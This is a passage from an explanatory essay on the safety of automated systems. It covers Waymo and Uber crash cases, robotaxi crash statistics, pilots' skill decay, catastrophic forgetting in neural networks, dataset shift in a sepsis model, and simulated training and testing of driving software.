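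Critics of Waymo's comparison argue that a careful person would have slowed down before the child appeared. A parent driving past a school at drop-off time knows that children get out of queued cars and may run towards the entrance without looking, so the parent can expect a child before seeing one. This understanding of the world can prevent an emergency in which even the fastest reaction would come too late.

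NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It opened the inquiry five days after the collision and also planned to look at how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits.

Waymo's comparison does not answer this criticism, because it concerns a human driver "in this same situation", which appears to mean one already travelling at 17 mph when the girl emerges. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish the ability to avoid entering a conflict from the ability to respond once in it, and NIEON measures only the response. The model also assumes that the driver initially expects everyone else to behave normally, so it does not cover the driver the critics have in mind, who already suspects that a child may run out.

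In its statement, Waymo replies that the girl appeared suddenly and that its car's quick braking made the impact much less severe. It addressed anticipation more directly when it later introduced ReD. Waymo says that ReD, unlike models of last-second reactions, can show how a competent driver foresees a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. This claim is reasonable because an earlier version of the model dealt with blocked views. But Waymo's announcement gives no result for Santa Monica, and the three scenarios that Schumann and colleagues tested all begin with another vehicle doing something dangerous.

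The critics' case also has a weakness, because it is easy to say afterwards that a careful driver would have been going at 10 mph. Many drivers may pass that queue at 17 mph or faster, well within the limit. Speed measurements from the same street at drop-off time would show how fast people drive there, and the speeds of the most careful drivers would make a better benchmark than those of an average driver or an imagined ideal one.

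In late 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat, which had been under the car for several seconds before the car pulled away. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reports that video shows a woman crouching beside the car and trying to lure the cat out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. Even without seeing the cat, a driver could have judged this from the woman's behaviour, because few people crouch beside a waiting car without a reason.

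### Early detection and late braking in Tempe

An automated car can also lose its advantage in reaction time if its software misinterprets what the sensors detect. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph. With braking of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 28 metres.

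During the next few seconds, the software classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. At several points it therefore treated her as stationary, although she was walking steadily towards the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian.

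The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. When the delay ended, it was too late to avoid the collision, and the engineers had not designed the system to brake as hard as possible just to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

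Uber relied on a safety operator behind the wheel to handle such emergencies, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. An attentive human driver might well have started braking before the software did.

Uber used the one-second delay to manage a tradeoff that every driver faces. A driver who waits for certainty will sometimes brake too late, but braking at every ambiguous movement means stopping constantly and may cause crashes behind. Uber's test car is poor evidence of how a 2026 robotaxi performs, but it shows why reaction time should be measured from the first visible sign of danger to effective braking, including any time the software spends on a wrong interpretation, rather than by sensor speed alone.

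### What average crash rates can and cannot show

Waymo often points to its overall safety record. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crash rates during driverless operation up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in Waymo's operating areas in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They estimated that the robotaxis had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused suspected serious injuries or deaths.

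These large differences favour the robotaxis in ordinary city driving. The estimate for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on very few robotaxi crashes. The human benchmark depends on police reports, which miss many minor collisions, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The benchmark is also an easier standard than NIEON because it covers drivers in general.

Raw crash counts are harder to interpret. The *Los Angeles Times* article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 by early October 2026. Waymo was adding cars over that period, so the increase does not show that each car became more dangerous. More than 80 per cent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and the Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186. Experts told the newspaper that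 the available safety data reflect limited operating conditions.

Even an accurate average could hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has one. Now suppose the robotaxis also have an injury crash every time they meet some unusual event that comes up once in ten million miles. This raises the fleet's rate only to 1.1 crashes per million miles, so it still looks much safer than the human drivers.

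More driving reduces uncertainty about rare crashes, but slowly. If a fleet covers 100 million miles without a particular kind of crash, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is still about three per 100 million miles. That calculation assumes the cars and conditions stay the same, but Waymo updates its software and expands into new areas. Simulated tests can supply many more examples of a dangerous event, provided engineers have thought to include it. Kusano and colleagues recognise that good overall results can hide poor performance in particular scenarios, which is why Waymo sets separate pass marks for different kinds of conflict.

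Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a fleet can perform well on average and still have a specific fault. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children off. In 2025, the regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a bus with its stop arm extended while students were getting off. By then, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. Based on that mileage and its discussions with Waymo, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

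Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 to make its cars stop for school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo later received its twentieth citation of the school year, after the company had said the problem was fixed. When asked about the federal investigation, Waymo cited its overall safety record, which is weak evidence that its cars stop for school buses. A year later, NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

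## Emergency skills after months without use, and networks after retraining

People gradually lose trained abilities they do not use, which psychologists call skill decay. Emergency skills are especially vulnerable because people seldom need them. A neural network's parameters do not change through disuse, but developers keep retraining their systems, and retraining can erase an ability.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

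In 1971, the psychologists Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that they had trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising faults.

Airline pilots seldom stop flying for four months, but computers now do much of the work during flights. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects pilots' skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and removed the automation in stages.

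The pilots' hand flying held up fairly well. While arriving at an airport on autopilot, they strayed more than 300 feet from 1 of 48 assigned altitudes. They strayed from 5 of 48 in each of the two hand-flown conditions, one with the flight director and one without it. The researchers found no reliable difference between the conditions in this phase, although only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without both aids. The pilots did worst in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

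The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. All 16 had learned the older method of navigating by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work it, but only one flew the whole sequence without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three went below the published minimum height. Four failed to begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart.

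The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. One failure was a blocked airspeed system, the kind of fault that began the Air France 447 accident. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 kept following the false readings until the stall warning sounded. Fourteen then lowered the nose, and only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times.

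These results fit the pattern from 1971, but Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. The test was also harder than a real flight in one respect, because the copilot worked for the researchers and offered no advice.

Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose practice when they stop following what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but with 16 people it is hard to rule out that the less attentive pilots were weaker to begin with. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument faults at their airline handled the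 failures no better than the others, perhaps because the airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had predicted much of this thirty years earlier, writing mostly about industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating a process can make its human operators' problems worse. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, usually the routine ones, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator loses the daily practice that maintained the skill, but a failure requires more skill than normal operation does.

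The same reasoning applies to knowledge. An operator who controls a plant by hand continually learns how it responds, while one who watches a screen learns much less and so has less knowledge to use when diagnosing a fault. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they acquired before the automation arrived, which their successors will not have. All of Casner's pilots had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments. The researchers warn that their reassuring result about hand control may not hold if airlines and flying schools cut back that early training.

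Better automation can therefore require more training. Operators get weekly practice at taking over from a system that fails every week, but if it fails once in ten years, they get none unless someone provides it. Automation may still make a plant or an aircraft safer overall, because the failures it prevents may outweigh the ones that operators handle badly. But a company cannot rely on operators to take over well just because they were once qualified.

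### How fast skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled results from 53 articles in which people learned something, went without practice and were tested again. They measured the loss in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's scores vary. There was almost no loss straight after training, but after more than a year it was about 1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that long would do worse than about nine in ten people fresh from training.

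The figure for a year is uncertain because it rests on three results, and the value in the results table is closer to 1.3. Loss also didn't increase steadily with time. It averaged 0.65 in studies that waited one to three months, less than the 1.01 in studies that waited a week or less. People don't regain skills by waiting, so the studies must have differed in other ways, such as the tasks they used. Most of the results came from laboratories, where volunteers have little reason to care about what they learned.

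On average, performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on mentally demanding tasks and by 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, also finds that accuracy fades faster. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. An operator who is out of practice may therefore act almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes. An earlier version of that analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), estimated that people lose all of their initial gains within one to two and a half years.

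Many emergency drills are fixed sequences of steps, and researchers disagree about how quickly people lose these skills. In their meta-analysis, Arthur and colleagues expected fixed sequences to fade faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, but found that they fade more slowly. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found that fixed sequences fade faster. Both found that skills for tasks with heavy mental demands are among the quickest to fade.

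### How often to practise

Researchers have studied refresher training most closely in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and breaths that people give when someone's heart stops. *Part 12* (2025), the American Heart Association's guidelines on teaching resuscitation, reports that CPR skills often decline within three months of a course. Yet people usually retrain only every one or two years.

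Seven randomised trials compared short booster sessions, held one to six months apart, with no boosters. The American Heart Association now recommends boosters after a conventional course. In one trial, nurses who practised monthly were the most likely to give excellent CPR a year later. But attendance fell as sessions became more frequent, so the nurses who kept coming may have been more motivated, and an employer might not get the same result from a whole staff.

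Less frequent practice may be enough. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no reliable difference between refreshers at three and six months. Overall scores averaged 96 and 95 per cent. Compression depth scores averaged 83 and 75 per cent, but the margins of error overlapped. Together, the trials support practising CPR every one to six months. Monthly sessions have the best results where people will attend them, and a gap of a year or two is too long.

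This interval does not apply to every emergency skill. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a review, reports that skill in emergency airway management and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. There is a good case for regularly practicing the thinking skills that Casner and colleagues tested, but there is no comparable set of trials to use in setting the interval.

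The CPR results also complicate the idea that people retain physical skills but forget mental ones. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training* (Onbasilar, von Groote and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies of schoolchildren. In the randomised trials, 78 per cent of the children made the simple decision to call the emergency services in a test straight after training, and 75 per cent did so six to eight months later. The quality of their chest compressions dropped markedly over the same period, although many of the individual comparisons were too uncertain to rule out chance.

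The most likely explanation is the amount of practice. An airline pilot has thousands of hours at the controls, while a child may have practised compressions for an hour. Psychologists call practice beyond the point of first success overlearning. Earlier reviews rated it the most important protection against forgetting, but Arthur and colleagues had too little variety in their data to test this well. Regular use probably helps in the same way. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* compared nurses from different hospital units. General-care nurses had lower knowledge scores at later reassessments, while critical-care nurses, who are likely to give CPR more often, showed no significant decline. The study could not track changes in individual nurses.

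### Why stored parameters do not fade

After training, the parameters of a neural network (a program whose parameters are adjustable connection strengths) are stored as numbers in a file, and running the network does not change them. If a car's software learned to brake for a stalled lorry and then goes five years without encountering one, it will still use the same calculation in the sixth year. An engineer can confirm that the numbers have not changed by comparing the file with the original, which nobody can do with a pilot's memory.

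A network doesn't lose abilities through disuse the way people can. But even if its parameters are perfectly preserved, it can receive worse information than it did when it was new, because cameras get scratched and sensors drift.

### How retraining overwrites an old ability

When a developer trains a network on something new, its parameters change, and it can lose an earlier ability. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network's abilities share parameters, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can spoil an old one.

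An invented example with only two parameters shows how this happens. Suppose a car's software calculates how hard to brake from a camera signal and a radar signal. Each signal is 1 if the sensor picks something up and 0 if it doesn't:

braking = *a* × camera + *b* × radar

A stalled car produces both a camera signal and a radar signal, and requires a braking force of 2. The developer trains the software on stalled cars and ends up with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which gives the correct force. When a plastic bag then drifts across the road, the camera detects it but the radar does not, so the software brakes with a force of 1 when it should not brake.

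The developer now trains the software on plastic bags alone. Each training step changes each parameter in proportion to the error and to the signal it multiplies. The error starts at 1, and if each step halves it, *a* falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and so on towards 0. The radar signal is 0 for every bag, so *b* stays at 1.

The car now ignores plastic bags, as the developer wanted, but it brakes for a stalled car with a force of only 1, half of what it needs. The error on bags shrank at every step, so the training results kept improving while the car was losing its old ability. The software could have handled both bags and stalled cars perfectly with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, but training on bags alone did not change *b*.

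McCloskey and Cohen reported in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989) that a small network trained to add one to other numbers rapidly lost those sums when they then trained it to add two. A person who learns the second set may mix up a few answers, but does not usually lose the first set that quickly.

### Replay and penalties

The most direct remedy is replay, in which developers mix old examples with the new ones. If the training data include both stalled cars and plastic bags, the total error reaches zero only at *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, so training moves the parameters to those values.

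Developers can also add a penalty for changing parameters that matter to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) introduced a well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Training then minimises this total:

error on the new task + *λ* × sum of (importance × change²)

A parameter's importance is an estimate of how much performance on the old task depends on it, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. In the braking example, both parameters matter equally for stalled cars. If each has an importance of 1, *λ* is 1, and the error is squared, training settles at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.

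| Training | *a* | *b* | Braking for a stalled car (should be 2) | Braking for a bag (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bags only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bags with a penalty | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bags with replay | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The penalty leaves the software halfway between the two tasks. It treats each parameter separately, so it cannot account for a higher *b* making up for a lower *a*. Larger networks have more room for a solution that suits both tasks, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to train one network on a series of Atari games with much less forgetting. That network still scored below separate networks trained on one game each.

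Replay does better here, but it requires developers to have kept the old data and to choose well from them. Choosing well is especially hard for rare situations. If one training example in 100,000 shows a certain emergency, and the developer replays 10,000 examples chosen at random, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them shows it. To protect an emergency skill, developers have to pick out those examples deliberately, which means knowing beforehand which emergencies matter. They can also leave the old parameters unchanged and add new ones, but the additions can still change what the whole system does.

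### Forgetting in large models

General-purpose AI models go through several rounds of training, and each later round could damage what the model learned earlier. The damage is usually partial. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models' answers to the same questions before and after further training. They counted the questions a model began to get wrong separately from those it began to get right.

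Harmon and colleagues measured losses and gains separately because the two can cancel out in an average score. They found low to moderate forgetting when developers trained a basic model to follow instructions or to reason, along with larger gains in mathematics and logic. Continued training on text from a specialist field caused moderate forgetting and smaller gains. Merging the parameters of different versions of a model, a proposed remedy, did not reliably help.

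How much a model forgets when it is retrained also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and learns from a score. When models reached similar performance on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning forgot less of their earlier abilities. The amount they forgot depended closely on how far training had shifted their answers on the new task. Reinforcement learning usually shifts them less because it starts from answers the model already tends to give.

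These experiments show that developers can measure and reduce forgetting in large models. They are less informative about emergencies, because researchers measure forgetting with standard sets of questions, which are unlikely to test an ability that a model needs once in a million uses. Forgetting is also hard to identify from outside a company. Some robotaxi faults have come back after software repairs, but this could also happen if the repairs never fully worked.

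### A fixed model in a changing world

A developer can avoid this kind of forgetting by never retraining the system, but distribution shift then occurs as the world changes after release.

Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, built the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was raising false alarms. Covid-19 had changed which patients were in the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean. The model's parameters had not deteriorated, but the relationship they recorded between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed.

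*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before each hospital group's first Covid-19 case with those in the three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

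The increase in alerts may not mean that the model had become less accurate, since Covid-19 patients were often very ill and some did develop sepsis. The model was also weak before the pandemic. In a separate study at Michigan, also published in 2021, Wong and other researchers found that it had missed about two thirds of the hospital's sepsis patients in 2018 and 2019. But the pandemic did change the model's behaviour within weeks, even though nobody had changed the software.

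In April 2020, an experienced doctor and a fixed model both had out-of-date knowledge of fevers. But the doctor knew there was a pandemic and could start to discount a fever as a sign of bacterial infection before anyone had collected new data, while the model had no way to use that news.

### Finding the loss before an emergency does

AI systems don't lose skills through disuse, but they can lose them when developers update the system, and they can become outdated when developers don't. Testing detects lost skills much more easily than it detects that a system is outdated. Before releasing an update, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same stored emergencies and look for any that the new version handles worse. One such test covers every copy of the system, whereas an airline has to examine its pilots one at a time. The test works only for emergencies that someone thought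 to store, and the developer has to check the results case by case because an average could hide a serious decline in one of them.

The same stored tests cannot detect when a model has become outdated, because an unchanged model will get the same score on an unchanged test every year, however much conditions have changed. Detecting the change takes recent cases with known outcomes, which may take years to accumulate for rare emergencies. A hospital can get an earlier warning by watching for unusual patterns, such as a sudden jump in alerts, but a gradual change in patients or treatments may not cause a jump.

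## Practice in simulation: billions of kilometres for a machine, fourteen runs for a pilot

Nobody can safely stage an engine failure with passengers aboard, so airline pilots practise emergencies in a simulator. Developers of self-driving cars also use simulators, but a computer can run thousands of simulated cars at once, day and night. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving program trained at Apple on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. When Landman and colleagues tested a new way of training airline pilots in 2018, each pilot flew 14 practice runs in about half an hour. Both kinds of practice worked, at least in simulation.

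### How Gigaflow trains a driver

Apple's simulator, Gigaflow, starts with eight artificial road maps containing 136 km of lanes and stretches, skews and flips them into 128 versions. It runs 38,400 separate worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users with random starting points and destinations.

A neural network controls each road user. It receives numbers rather than camera images. These describe the road user's own speed and position, the nearby road edges and traffic lights, and the size, position and speed of the nearest other road users. Every 0.3 seconds the network chooses one of 12 combinations of speeding up, slowing down and steering.

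The network learns by reinforcement learning, so it needs a score. It gains points for reaching its destination and for keeping to its lane, and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and jerky driving. The deduction for a collision is:

points lost = *a* + 0.1 × speed in metres per second

The simulator gives each road user a random value of *a* between 0 and 3, which affects how many points it loses in a collision. At 10 metres per second, a road user loses four points if *a* is 3, but only one if *a* is 0. The simulator varies most of the other rewards and deductions in the same way. As a result, some simulated drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

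All the road users are copies of one network, which learns from everything that happens to them as they act against or alongside one another. This method is called self-play. Each copy receives its own settings but not its neighbours', so it has to handle drivers whose intentions are hidden from it.

Most emergencies arise from the traffic itself. The researchers scripted none, but they made some drivers erratic. Up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. In a fifth of the episodes, all the traffic lights are off.

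One computer with eight graphics processors simulates 7.2 million km an hour, so 1.6 billion km takes a little over nine days. Summed over all the simulated road users, that is about 9,500 years of driving. At the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of motorway traffic to merge into one. At first, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After about 3 million km they sometimes merged from the farthest lane, and after about 90 million km they all got through every time. The cars needed the full 1.6 billion km to master a harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights.

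### Results on outside benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the network on three driving benchmarks that other groups had built, without training it on any of the benchmarks' data. Each of the best earlier systems was specialised for one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow's score out of 100 | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
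| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

These are good results for a network that had never seen a human drive, but the lead on nuPlan is small, and the researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves because that benchmark has none. NuPlan and Waymax take their scenes from recordings of real traffic, including some real sensor errors. Once a scene begins, though, the other cars follow a simple formula for keeping their distance, so the network was not tested with human drivers who could react to it.

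The network had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault. In a fifth of the CARLA infractions, pedestrians or cyclists darted into the road and did not react to the car. The researchers blamed the benchmark for these, arguing that a network could avoid such collisions only by overfitting to this type of scene. That may be true in the simulation, but a real child who runs out from behind an SUV may not react in time either. A careful driver would slow down beforehand, and it would be useful to know whether the network does.

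In a separate test, the network drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. The researchers compare this with about one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. The network's incidents were counted more strictly, since any collision or departure from the road qualified, but its traffic was much easier because every other driver was a copy of the same network set to drive cautiously.

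All of this happened in simulation, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they cannot claim the network would work on real roads without further work on transferring it. They also left out most of perception. The network receives a clean list of nearby objects, so it gets little practice with misclassified ones, which were the Uber car's problem in Tempe.

### Concentrating on dangerous moments

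Most driving is uneventful, even in a simulator full of erratic drivers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that a system encounters fewer dangerous situations to learn from as it becomes safer.

Gigaflow deals with this by leaving predictable experience out of training. A second network predicts how many points a road user will go on to score. When events turn out almost exactly as predicted, there is little to learn from them, so the software discards them. This removes about 80 per cent of the simulated experience and makes training 2.3 times faster. In a smaller experiment, a network trained without this filter also drove worse on one of the CARLA tests.

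Dense reinforcement learning, which Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, applies a similar idea to testing by training the cars around the test vehicle rather than the vehicle itself. University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* explains that the researchers removed long stretches of normal driving from the training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. The surrounding cars learned to create situations that force the test vehicle to act.

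The researchers then drove a real automated car among virtual traffic on test tracks in Michigan. The university says that testing on real roads would require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and that the researchers' method cut the number of test miles needed by 99.99 per cent, a factor of 10,000. In its headline, the university claims a factor of 1,000 for time and cost.

### Estimating the risk of a rare event

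A test full of terrible drivers will produce far more crashes than ordinary traffic, so a developer can't read the real crash rate directly from the results. The developer has to correct for how much more common each dangerous situation is in the simulator than on real roads.

Suppose a car crashes in one of every million ordinary runs. If *p* is the probability of a crash and *N* is the number of runs, the typical relative error in the estimated crash rate is:

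relative error = √((1 − *p*) / (*N* × *p*))

Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs, which would include about 100 crashes. An error of 10 per cent means the estimate will fall within 10 per cent of the truth about two times in three. If the simulator makes the crash happen in one run in ten, the same formula gives 900 runs, with about 90 crashes. The error depends mainly on the number of crashes, so making them more common greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes nearly four times as many runs in both cases.

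The correction uses importance weights. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the run in ordinary traffic / probability of the run in the simulator

In this example, the crash is 100,000 times as common in the simulator as in ordinary traffic, so each crash counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. Ninety crashes then add up to 0.0009, and dividing by 900 runs gives one in a million, the correct rate.

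This works so well because every crash has the same weight. In practice, the simulator may exaggerate the frequency of some causes more than others. Suppose half the real crashes involve a driver who runs a red light and half involve a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. If the simulator produces mostly red-light crashes, the few pedestrian crashes get very large weights, and the estimate varies widely depending on how many of them occur.

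| How often the simulator produces a crash | Runs needed for a 10 per cent error | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| As often as in ordinary traffic | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 run in 10, with both causes equally common | 900 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 run in 10, but only 1 in 1,000 involves a pedestrian | About 25,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 run in 10, and none involves a pedestrian | 900 | 1 in 2 million |

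The last row is the most dangerous case. If the simulator cannot produce a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, there are no such runs to reweight, and the estimate settles at half the true rate. The results don't reveal the mistake, because the error looks as small as in the second row and more runs make the wrong estimate look more certain.

Like every simulator, Gigaflow leaves some things out. According to *SHRED* (2026), which presents a different self-play training method, all road users in Gigaflow move by the same vehicle equations. A pedestrian is in effect a very small car that cannot step sideways or turn on the spot. The equations also have no term for tyre grip, so cars never skid on ice. Gigaflow detects collisions but does not simulate what happens afterwards, so the network never practises avoiding a car that has just been knocked into its lane.

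Whether a developer needs importance weights depends on how quickly it can complete each run. If a run lasts ten seconds, 100 million runs are about 32 years of driving, which Gigaflow could simulate in less than an hour. With a real car on a test track, only the 900 runs are feasible. Simulators that also generate realistic camera images fall in between because they are much slower than Gigaflow.

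### Generating crashes from real ones

Developers can fill some of the gaps in a simulator with scenes based on real crashes. Waymo, for example, tested its software in simulated conflicts taken from fatal collisions. But detailed crash records are scarce, so researchers are also trying to generate new scenes from a few recorded ones.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, a program that generates crash scenarios. It starts with a recording of ordinary traffic, in which an AI model that can interpret images and text picks out two road users who might plausibly collide. CrashSim then finds a similar real crash and adapts its movements and timing to the recorded scene. The researchers generated more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes this way and tested five driving programs on them. The differences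 in safety between the programs were clearer than on ordinary recordings.

They also found a flaw in two earlier generators. Drivers usually brake before a real crash, but in these generators' scenes the other car mostly kept accelerating towards the test car. A program trained on such scenes would practise for attacks rather than accidents. The scenes would also add little to an estimate of the real crash rate, because a run that almost never happens in real traffic has a weight close to zero.

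Lu and colleagues built a different generator, which lets simulated road users drive normally until a risky situation develops, then shifts their behaviour towards patterns found in human crash data. Both generators depend on records of human accidents. These are a sensible starting point because other drivers will keep making human mistakes around driverless cars, but the records will contain few of the mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

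### Fourteen practice runs for pilots

Pilots cannot practise a million emergencies, so which ones they practise, and how, matters a great deal. Landman and colleagues, who had earlier surprised pilots with a stall, suspected that predictable exercises teach pilots to handle only the exercise itself, not a real emergency. They divided 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 8,400 flying hours, into two groups of ten, mostly at random but with a few changes to balance the groups' experience.

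The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, unlike the airliners they flew at work. If one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer hold the aircraft level against one engine at full power. At such speeds, adding power makes the problem worse.

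Both groups flew 14 practice runs, made up of six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder failure, and four low passes with an engine failure. For one group, the researchers mixed up the order and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the failure. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the failure and the right response after the first run of each pair. The other group knew in advance what would fail and practised nearly identical runs in blocks.

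In the final test, the right engine slowly fell to 40 per cent power during take-off from an unfamiliar airport. The left engine faltered for three seconds, and the pilots heard that both engines were now unreliable. Later, the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately, but never together, and none of their 14 practice runs had included a landing. They could land safely by staying fast, or by using little power and descending steeply. Reducing power on the left engine to match the right more closely also helped.

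| Result in the final test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when slowing to 80 knots | 19 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Share of the last part of the flight spent using uneven throttle to steady the aircraft | 46 per cent | 18 per cent |

Of the eight pilots in the predictable group who missed the runway, four came down somewhere else and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in this group wrongly added power as they were losing control of the roll.

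Both groups took a little over 20 seconds to identify the engine failure, so faster identification does not explain why the varied group did better. The pilots with varied practice said they found the events easier to understand, and their use of the throttle suggests that they did understand them better.

In another test, the airspeed display gradually began to read too low, a fault that neither group had practised, and both performed about equally well. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots a principle about uneven thrust that they could use in new circumstances, but not a general skill for emergencies.

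The groups were small, and the pilots took the test soon after practising, so the study does not show whether the advantage lasts. This matters to airlines because people lose emergency skills within months. Three pilots in the varied group had lost control of the roll during practice and may have learned from it. When Landman and colleagues excluded these three, the difference in successful landings was still statistically significant.

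### Varied practice for machines

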